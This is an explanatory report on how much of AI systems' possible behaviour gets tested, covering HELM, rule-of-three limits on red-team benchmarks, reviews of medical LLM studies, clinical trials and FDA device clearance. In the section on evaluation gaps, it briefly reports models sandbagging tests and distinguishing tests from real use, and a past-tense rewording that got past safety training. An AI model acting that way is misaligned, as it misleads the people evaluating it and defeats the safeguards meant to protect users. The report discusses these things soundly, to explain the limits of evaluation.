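# How much of what could be tested in AI systems is tested

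## What counts as a check, and how coverage is measured

AI evaluation measures what AI systems do, and what follows when people use them, so that someone can decide whether and how to use them. Developers evaluate their own systems before release, and academics, government bodies and companies that buy the systems evaluate them before or after release. When an AI system did one thing, such as playing chess or reading handwritten digits, a single test could cover much of what it did. Most systems in wide use today are general-purpose, so the same model drafts letters, writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs. The range of possible tests has grown with the range of uses, and evaluators cover only part of it. Their coverage can be expressed as a number if someone has listed what could be tested and counted the items that anyone has tested.

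### What a check consists of

A check, or evaluation, is any systematic test of what an AI system does, from a quiz to a clinical trial. To check a chatbot that helps people fill in tax forms, an evaluator has to choose a system (a particular version of the chatbot, with particular instructions and tools), a task (working out a deduction), a setting (a tidy typed question, or someone on a phone with half the papers missing) and a group of users (accountants, or first-time filers writing in a second language). The evaluator also needs a measure, such as the share of correct amounts, and a method for getting it. Who the evaluator is also matters, because the company that sells the chatbot and a tax authority may look for different things. Changing any one of these makes it a different check, possibly with a different outcome.

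Most checks use one or more of six methods. A benchmark gives every system the same fixed set of tasks and scores the answers by the same rule. In expert grading, specialists mark the system's answers, usually against written criteria. In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke the system into harmful or broken behaviour. In a user study, researchers observe people using the system. A randomised trial assigns people or cases by chance to use the system or go without it, so that a difference in results is evidence that the system caused it. Monitoring in use tracks real traffic, complaints and incidents after release.

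The number of possible checks is the product of all these choices. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, sorts what evaluators measure into six groups: performance, fairness, safety, robustness and reliability, other features of behaviour such as preferences, and cost. It also distinguishes three sorts of evaluator: researchers, deployers and regulators. Suppose the tax chatbot has 5 versions, 40 tasks, 4 settings and 10 groups of users. With six measures, six methods and three sorts of evaluator, there are 864,000 combinations. A general-purpose system with 1,000 tasks instead of 40 has 21.6 million. Many of these would be pointless, such as a regulator running a randomised trial of typing errors, but removing nine in ten still leaves more than two million.

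*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project known as HELM, reports 4,939 runs, each testing one language model on one set of tasks. Access to commercial models cost $38,001, and the openly available models used about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time. At the same averages per run, 21.6 million runs would cost about $166 million and use about 85 million processor hours. This is a crude extrapolation from 2022 prices, and it assumes that every check is automatic and needs no patients, lawyers or volunteers.

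The list of possible tasks is open-ended because users combine tasks freely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. If tasks vary along several dimensions, such as length, difficulty and language, the number of samples needed to cover them equally well grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten values per dimension, three dimensions give a thousand combinations and six give a million.

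Neighbouring combinations sometimes give similar results, so an evaluator may not need to test them all. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness (holding up when the input contains things like typing errors) and fairness rose and fell together across their tests. But they also found that one large model correctly answered 72.6 percent of questions about books and film scripts in the ordinary version of a test, and 38.9 percent after the testers disturbed the wording. Another model, OPT, scored 79.1 percent on a test of common sense when it received each possible answer in a separate prompt, and 30.2 percent, close to guessing, when it received the options together. These were models from 2022, and later ones may be steadier, but an evaluator can only find out which combinations are redundant by running a fair number of them.

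In practice, evaluators use a narrow range of the possible methods. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had raters describe 36 benchmarks, competitions and datasets by 18 features. Nearly all used fixed datasets, most relied on automatic scoring, and most tested an AI system working alone, without people. The raters judged about 80 percent to have realistic content, but most of the testing did not take place in real-world settings. The selection favoured popular tests, nearly all made for research, so it represents well-known tests better than those product teams run privately.

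### Coverage and weighted coverage

Coverage is the share of items on a reference list that someone has tested. The list may consist of tasks, risks, occupations or anything else one could test. An item may count as tested if anyone has tested it at least once, or only if it has been tested to a stated standard, such as a test with real users. These two definitions can give very different figures for the same list.

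Plain coverage treats all items as equals. Weighted coverage gives each item $i$ a weight $w_i$ for its use, its value or the harm at stake:

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ over the tested items}}{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ over all items}}$$

If people use a chatbot in four ways, which make up 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent of its traffic, and evaluators have tested only the last two, plain coverage is two out of four, or 50 percent. Coverage weighted by traffic is 8 plus 2, or 10 percent, because the two untested uses make up the other 90 percent.

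Weighting by harm can reverse this. The table multiplies each use's traffic by an invented figure for how bad a failure would be, on the assumption that all four uses fail equally often.

| Use | Share of traffic | Harm per failure (invented units) | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | 70% | 1 | 13% |
| General questions | 20% | 1 | 4% |
| Writing code | 8% | 5 | 8% |
| Doses of medicine | 2% | 200 | 75% |

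The evaluators who tested only code and doses have 83 percent coverage when cases are weighted by harm. A team that tested only drafting and general questions would have 90 percent by traffic and 17 percent by harm. Which team did the better job depends on what the count is for, and somebody has to decide that before counting. Burden's formal account of testing allows either choice. He separates a task from the distribution of cases an evaluator draws from it, and that distribution may follow how often cases occur or deliberately favour the important ones.

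Both kinds of weight are hard to obtain. The companies that run the systems hold most of the data on traffic shares, and harm weights require guessing how often and how badly a system fails, which is part of what the test was supposed to find out. Plain coverage avoids these guesses, but it depends on how finely the list is divided. If someone splits "drafting text" into seven kinds of document, the list grows to ten items and plain coverage drops from 50 to 20 percent, even though the amount of testing hasn't changed. Weighted coverage stays at 10 percent because the seven new items share the original item's 70 percent weight.

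### HELM: listing first, then counting

Earlier collections of language tests mostly gathered existing datasets. For HELM, Liang and colleagues first described what one might want to test. They defined a scenario as a task in a domain and a language, such as answering questions about clinical notes in English. They drew tasks from the subject list of ACL 2022, a large conference on language technology, and divided domains by the kind of text, who wrote it and when. They also listed measures. They then chose 16 core scenarios and seven measures to run, partly for breadth and partly based on what their resources allowed. The measures were accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

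HELM's 16 core scenarios and seven measures make 112 pairs, and HELM covered 98 of them, or 87.5 percent. Before HELM, the 30 models in the study had been tested on an average of 17.9 percent of the core scenarios, even when Liang and colleagues pooled results from many papers and accepted any test conditions. Some well-known models had no public results. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common, so nobody could use them to compare the two models. HELM raised the average to 96.0 percent, and technical problems with particular models account for the remaining gap.

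The 17.9 percent showed disorder much more clearly than any complaint about missing tests could have, but it needs careful reading. Liang and colleagues counted 405 datasets across the major papers on language models, so developers had tested a good deal, but they had tested different things. The figure measures how little their choices overlapped with a list that did not yet exist. The 96.0 percent is coverage of 16 scenarios that the same team had picked in order to run them. Coverage of the whole space that HELM described would be tiny and hard even to calculate. The core scenarios were all in English and left out dialogue. Liang and colleagues acknowledged these limits, and added that people will not be able to conceive of the full range of tasks until the technology prompts them to.

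Such breadth was hard to keep up. A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original "quite heavyweight" in *HELM Lite* and released a smaller version. They dropped the calibration measure because many newer commercial models no longer provided the probabilities it needs, the search test because it had been very expensive to run, and the robustness and fairness tests, which they said had tracked accuracy closely. That last cut is defensible in a way the others are not, because it removed measurements that had added little. The smaller version also added medicine, law and translation, although for law it used only 5 of the 162 tasks in the benchmark it borrowed from. More specialised versions followed, including one for medical tasks. The software went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models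 (HELM)*.

### Four kinds of gap

An item can be missing from a count because no test for it exists. Liang and colleagues, for example, knew of few, if any, datasets of text written by elderly speakers. In other cases a test exists, but nobody has run it on the system in question. Much of what HELM added filled gaps of this second kind, since many of the models and datasets were already public but had not been brought together.

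Someone may also have run a test without publishing the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to write, says that developers know how their models did on internal evaluations but that much of this information never reaches outsiders. A count based on published documents is therefore a lower limit on how much testing took place, because an outsider can't tell whether a missing test was never run or just never published.

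The remaining kind of gap is the hardest to see because the item looks covered: a result is public, but it is a poor guide to real use. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They give several reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure (they lack construct validity), for instance because a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice question. In experiments, some models have also done worse on a test than they could, which is known as sandbagging, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Even a sound benchmark may miss what matters after release. In one study they cite, language models given extra training to sound warm made errors such as endorsing false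 beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also cannot foresee every way in which a system will fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round the safety training of some models.

Depending on the gap, somebody has to write a missing test, run an unused one, publish a withheld result or replace an uninformative test. These gaps also make "coverage" ambiguous. Suppose a list has 100 risks. Tests exist for 60, a developer has run 35 of them and published results for 20, and 5 of the published results come from conditions close to real use. Any of these four numbers could be reported as the list's coverage, so the reported figure could be as low as 5% or as high as 60%.

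### What a test without failures shows

If an item is covered, the test resembles real use, and the system passes every time, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. If a system fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if $n$ independent trials drawn from real use show no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, and gives it as valid for $n$ above 30.

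*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts, has 520 items, and a model that produces no harmful answer to any of them may still do so at a rate of up to 0.57 percent, or one in 174. The largest set that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which lowers the limit to 0.14 percent. A model with a real flaw will often pass such tests. The table shows Kaur's calculations of the chance that a model gives no harmful answers at various true failure rates.

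| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a failure occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, a service with a million conversations a day would produce a hundred failures daily, but a test of 520 trials would miss the problem 19 times out of 20. Tests of ordinary size do well at detecting common failures. About 300 trials without a failure are enough to put the rate below 1 percent. Kaur argues against critics who treat safety benchmarks as close to worthless.

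The $3/n$ figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators ask for the same calculation when a side effect has not appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. The limit also holds only under the two conditions in the rule, and AI tests often break both. Test writers tend to produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the rest. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, a test is only about 29 percent as informative as one with the same number of independent prompts, so 520 prompts count for roughly 150. Test prompts can also differ from real use. Kaur compared two adversarial benchmarks with 9,089 actual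 user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Without reason to think that the trials resemble use, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

More trials help where a computer can generate and mark them. Good models score about the same on ordinary benchmarks of school mathematics, but *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports differences between them when each evaluation used a million samples of problems built from templates. On one template, one model failed 0.025 percent of the time and another 0.061 percent. Even where a model made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate was 0.00053 percent, about one in 190,000. Few tasks outside mathematics and software allow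 testing at this scale. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents, credits Littlewood and Strigini (1993) with an old finding in safety engineering that very many trials are needed to establish a very small failure probability.

Skilled adversarial testing partly avoids this problem, because it looks for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. In an illustration with invented rates, Kaur supposes a red-team campaign that would break 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. To shift the odds as much between a failure rate of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, and the calculation is valid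 only if someone has measured how often the campaign breaks models known to be unsafe and how often it breaks acceptable ones. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the success rate against models known to be unsafe.

The rule of three also affects weighted coverage. If an evaluator draws 1,000 conversations at random from the chatbot with four uses, about 700 will concern drafting and about 20 will concern doses of medicine. If none contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.4 percent for drafting and about 14 percent for doses, so the test shows least about the use where failures could do the most harm. To lower the limit for doses to 0.1 percent, the evaluator would need some 3,000 conversations about doses. Getting that many would require either drawing about 150,000 conversations at random or identifying the dose conversations first and sampling only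 from those.

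## Medical language models: thousands of studies, few with patients

One in six American adults consults an AI chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), and some clinicians use the same models to write notes and suggest diagnoses. Researchers have published several thousand tests of how well the models do these things, but very few involved a patient whose care the model could affect.

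### How 4,609 studies divide

The largest count comes from *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), which found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, or about three a day. Chen and colleagues used language models to help find and sort the studies because there were too many to review comfortably by hand.

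| What the study used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37.0% |
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40.3% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 22.7% |
| – of these, prospective randomised trials | 19 | 0.4% of all studies |

An exam-style task might be a multiple-choice question from a licensing exam, and a simulated scenario might be an invented patient. A study can use real patient data without involving the model in anyone's care, for example by giving it old hospital notes years after the patient went home. There was one prospective randomised trial for every 90 exam-style studies.

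The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because a language model sorted the studies. If it put one study in a hundred in the wrong group, 46 studies would be misplaced, which would hardly matter for the large groups but is more than twice the number of randomised trials. Such trials are fairly easy to recognise, though, since authors tend to identify them in the title. Even if Chen and colleagues missed half of them, randomised trials would make up less than 1 percent of the studies.

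At least a quarter of the studies had a sample of fewer than 30. By the rule of three, a model that makes no mistakes in 30 cases could still have an error rate of about 10 percent. The studies also tested a narrow range of models. OpenAI's models made up 65.7 percent of those tested and Google's Gemini and Bard 13.1 percent, leaving about a fifth for all other developers combined.

Chen and colleagues also collected 1,046 head-to-head comparisons between models and humans, and the models did better in 33 percent of them. Humans did not necessarily do better in the other 67 percent, because a comparison can end in a tie. The 33 percent figure is hard to use on its own because it combines very different comparisons, and the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had.

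### Why 5 percent and 22.7 percent do not make a trend

An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues, in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined 519 studies. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that only 5 percent of them used data from real patient care. This figure and Chen and colleagues' 22.7 percent probably don't measure the same thing, though some of the apparent fourfold improvement in a short time may be real.

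*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the 5 percent more narrowly, as studies that used electronic health records. X-rays or messages from patients could count as real patient data without coming from a health record. The periods also overlap. Chen and colleagues' count starts in January 2022, so it combines early studies with recent ones and can't serve as a later measurement.

Other reviews suggest that the definition of real patient data matters a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found 187 studies of language models in eye medicine up to November 2024. By their definition, which included clinical information, examination results and images, 24.1 percent used real patient data. That is slightly above Chen and colleagues' 22.7 percent, although the ophthalmology search ended ten months earlier. A broad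 definition could plausibly explain much of the gap between 5 and 22.7 percent, though eye medicine is only one specialty and another quarter of its studies didn't make clear where their data came from.

Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, put the share at 32 percent. They had excluded invented cases with no traceable link to a real one, which raises the share. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, screened 5,520 records and kept 78 studies. In 11 percent of those studies, the model had been part of real clinical work, which is a stricter standard.

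| Review | Studies | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* review | 519 | Data from real patient care | 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,609 | Real patient data | 22.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 187 | Patient information, test results or images | 24.1% |
| Gorenshtein and colleagues | 31 | Health records or other clinical data | 32% |
| Ferreira and Rosa | 78 | Use within real clinical work | 11% |
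| Zhang and colleagues | 187 | Use in a real eye clinic | 2.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,609 | Prospective randomised trial | 0.4% |

The number of trials is better evidence of change, because people disagree less about what counts as a trial. It is rising from a very low base. In November 2024, *Large language models in medicine* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) found only 5 published trials, with 22 more under way. Chen and colleagues counted 19 randomised trials by September 2025. At least four more have appeared since. Two came out in January 2026: *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The other two, from Kenya and South Korea, come up below.

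### The qualities that studies leave out

The *JAMA* review sorted tests by seven qualities: accuracy, comprehensiveness (whether an answer covers everything that matters), factuality (whether its claims and sources hold up), robustness, fairness, deployment metrics such as speed and cost, and calibration. Of its 519 studies, 95.4 percent measured accuracy, 15.8 percent fairness, 4.6 percent deployment metrics and 1.2 percent calibration.

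Zhang and colleagues applied the same list to eye medicine and found nearly the same pattern. Of 187 studies, 94.1 percent measured accuracy and five, or 2.7 percent, measured calibration. Calibration should be tested more often. A doctor can work with a model that is wrong a fifth of the time if it signals low confidence in those cases. If the model is equally confident whether right or wrong, the doctor has to check every answer and loses most of the time saved.

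Only 10.2 percent of the eye studies gave the models any images, although imaging is central to eye medicine, and only 12.8 percent tested a language other than English. Even accuracy, which 176 studies assessed, lacks a usable estimate. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 evaluations of diagnosis, the average accuracy was 59 percent, but results varied so much between studies that the older GPT-3.5 came out ahead of GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that some studies asked much harder questions than others.

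*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) used a different list, with 11 domains based on the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business. Of the 247 studies it included, 57.9 percent reported on accuracy, but only 17 studies reported on robustness, 11 on verifiability, 2 on privacy and none on security.

The 37.7 percent share for fairness and inclusiveness is more than twice the share in the *JAMA* review, and I would treat it with caution.

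Matsuoka and colleagues used a language model to help sort studies by keyword, and the keywords for this domain included "concise" and "comprehensive" alongside "bias" and "fair". A study that only rated how complete an answer was could therefore count as a test of fairness. They checked the sorting by comparing the assigned domains with the type of metric and found 98.9 percent agreement. This shows that the sorting was consistent, but no human raters checked whether it was correct. Counts at or near zero are less affected, since loose keywords are more likely to raise a count than lower it. Matsuoka and colleagues say that the gaps are in reporting and do not show that the models perform badly.

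*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 142 studies in which people graded models' answers, and uses 17 dimensions, including empathy, to describe what the graders assessed. This list does not require researchers to ask a model the same question more than once. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that most infectious disease studies asked each question only once, so they could not tell whether a good answer was reliable or lucky.

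### A clinicians' list of 121 tasks

These reviews count what researchers did. MedHELM, a medical version of HELM, provides a list of tasks to compare those counts against. Its team drafted 98 tasks and asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to criticise them. The clinicians rated the draft 4.21 out of 5 for completeness and made 107 comments. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, ranging from proposing diagnoses to generating billing codes. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), pairs the list with 37 benchmarks and reports that they cover every subcategory.

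Coverage of the tasks themselves is probably much lower. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each. If each of the 37 benchmarks tested a single, different task, together they would cover 31 percent of the 121 tasks. A broad benchmark may cover several tasks, which would raise the figure, but others overlap. MedQA, MedMCQA, HeadQA and Medbullets, for example, are all sets of medical questions in the same subcategory. To get at least one benchmark for every subcategory, the team found 19 existing benchmarks, reworked 5 datasets and made 13 new tests, 12 of them from health records.

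Testing models on the tasks in the list revealed weaknesses in areas that few studies had covered. In the *JAMA* review, billing codes and prescriptions each made up 0.2 percent of the applications tested. When the MedHELM team tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, billing codes were among the tasks with the worst results. The models scored between 0.53 and 0.63 on administrative work as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 1, and between 0.76 and 0.89 on communication with patients. General rankings were also a poor guide to medical performance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general tests to the 44th on medical ones.

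Some of these scores have a weak basis. A jury of three language models scored the 13 benchmarks with free-text answers. On a sample of 56 answers, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The jury is therefore about as good as a clinician at scoring answers, but clinicians don't agree much on what a good answer is.

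MedHELM covers tasks done by clinicians, administrators, researchers and support staff, but not those of people at home who ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

### When members of the public use the chatbot

Bean and colleagues tested that case. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

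When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and the group without a chatbot did better than all three groups with one. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3 percent of the time, compared with less than 44.2 percent for their users, who did about as well as the people without a chatbot.

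In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because users left things out. The user's first message gave incomplete information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

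Tests without human participants would have missed this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how users did. In some cases, models scored above 80 percent on the questions while users scored below 20 percent. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people, and their results on individual scenarios were unrelated to the human results.

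Part of the gap between 94.9 and 34.5 percent may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances. Scoring can't explain the gap in choosing what to do, where everyone gave one answer, or why people with a chatbot did poorly compared with the group without one. A more serious limit is that the participants were paid volunteers reading about someone else's symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users, and only another study with users could settle it. Such a study need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, not counting staff and software.

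Doctors can be misled by a model's mistakes too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 skin cases without knowing that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on its mistakes. Testing the model alone would not have shown this effect on the doctors.

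### Trials in real care

The largest of the recent trials took place in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. About half had an assistant built on GPT-4o inside their record system. It read what they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and a panel of physicians judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

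Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0 percent in the group without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. For example, one clinic had 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the assistant did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

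Officers with the assistant did better on other measures. They wrote more complete notes, and reviewers more often found their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Expert grading alone would have made the trial look like a success. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, reviewers rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5 percent in full. The reviewers judged 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

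The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. To detect modest differences in rare events such as death or hospital admission, it would have needed more than 100,000 patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general problem that outcomes researchers can trace to the model tend to matter less to patients, while outcomes such as death have many other causes. The Kenyan clinics were also urban, private and already well run. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product fell outside its remit, so nobody was required to run such a trial.

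The newest trial is much smaller. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, 2026) enrolled 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals. One group used a chatbot that took their own clinical values into account, another used a general version with the same medical sources, and the third received standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than those with the general one. The comparison with standard care, which tests whether the personalised chatbot is better than no chatbot, found no statistically significant difference, and only 14 patients per group completed the study.

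Google recently tested chatbots that prepare people for medical appointments. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two structured assistants with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. No group prepared without a chatbot, so the study can show which kind helps more, but not whether using one is better than preparing without it.

Another Google system, AMIE, took medical histories from 98 patients of a Boston clinic before their appointments. Schaekermann announced the study on Google's blog in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but the study had no comparison group. By the rule of three,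 no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent. That is a good reason to run a larger study, but physicians should keep watching the conversations.

### Exam questions as a first filter

Defenders of exam-style tests can reply that nobody should run a trial with a model that doesn't know medicine, and that exam questions are a cheap way to find out whether it does. They can add that a first filter only needs to reject models that certainly won't help patients, not predict which ones will. They are right about the cost. The MedHELM team estimated that running a model through 35 benchmarks, including exam questions, cost at most $800 to $1,800.

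The filter rejects some models. Three small open models that a clinic could run on modest hardware scored between 19 and 41 percent on Medbullets, one of the question sets in MedHELM. Bean and colleagues' results don't count against using tests as a filter, although people often cite them as if they did. They chose three models that already did well on their own. Their study shows that passing is not enough, but it didn't test whether models that fail would do just as well with users.

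Licensing exams no longer screen out any of the leading models. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports on a comparison of three general models with two specialised medical tools. All five scored between 88 and 97 percent on licensing questions, so a hospital with a pass mark of 80 percent would have accepted them all. In realistic medical conversations, they ranged from 61 to 88 percent. Gemini led on the exam and GPT in the conversations, but the two specialised tools came last in both, so the exam ranking was roughly right.

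A filter also needs to run only once per version of a model. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 models on 326,000 questions from 93 datasets in a single study, *OpenMedEval*. After that, another small study of ChatGPT on one specialty's exam adds little unless it covers a language or field that the large collections lack. A first filter is worth having, but that justifies a few large studies, kept up to date, not 1,704 studies.

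Exam questions will still be needed to check new models, because trials take too long. The Kenyan trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and by the time its results came out in June 2026, newer models were available. A clinic that wants to switch to one of them can't wait a year for another trial. It could at least run the old and new models on the same questions to see whether the new one has lost any medical knowledge, and have a few dozen staff use the new one on test cases to see whether they still understand its advice.

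## AI medical devices cleared in the United States: what is tested before sale

A company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease in the United States usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, which researchers can use as a reference, and summaries of the evidence behind its decisions. The list held about 1,450 devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and most of them are for radiology, cardiology and neurology. It omits much medical software because the legal definition of a device excludes administrative programs, wellness apps, electronic patient records, and some programs that advise health professionals who can check the reasons for the advice.

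### Three routes to market

A maker's route to market depends mainly on how risky the device is and whether something similar is already on sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) classifies 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024 by route. Two were exempt from review, and the rest divide as follows.

| Route | Type of device | What the maker has to show | Devices |
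|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, similar to a device on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 877 (97.1%) |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no equivalent on the market | That the device is itself safe and effective | 22 (2.4%) |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 2 (0.2%) |

For a 510(k), the maker compares the new device's intended use, technology and performance with those of a device already legally on sale, which FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* calls the predicate. The maker can often show equal performance by running the software on stored scans or by doing technical tests that involve no patient data, so many devices need no trial.

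The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so the evidence for both devices may rest on comparisons with even older ones. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI, according to research cited in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025). A device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it, according to Windecker and colleagues.

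### How 1,357 devices became three

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the devices authorised up to 5 December 2025. They used a program to search the FDA's 510(k) summary pages for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials, then checked the links by hand. They found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5 percent. Twelve of the 34 had results on the register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication.

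| Specialty | Share with a linked trial | Devices with a linked trial |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller specialties combined | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |

Abulibdeh and colleagues classified the 34 trials by primary endpoint, the main result each trial was set up to measure. In three trials, this was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to manage daily activities. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for health, and the remaining three measured processes such as the efficiency of work in the clinic.

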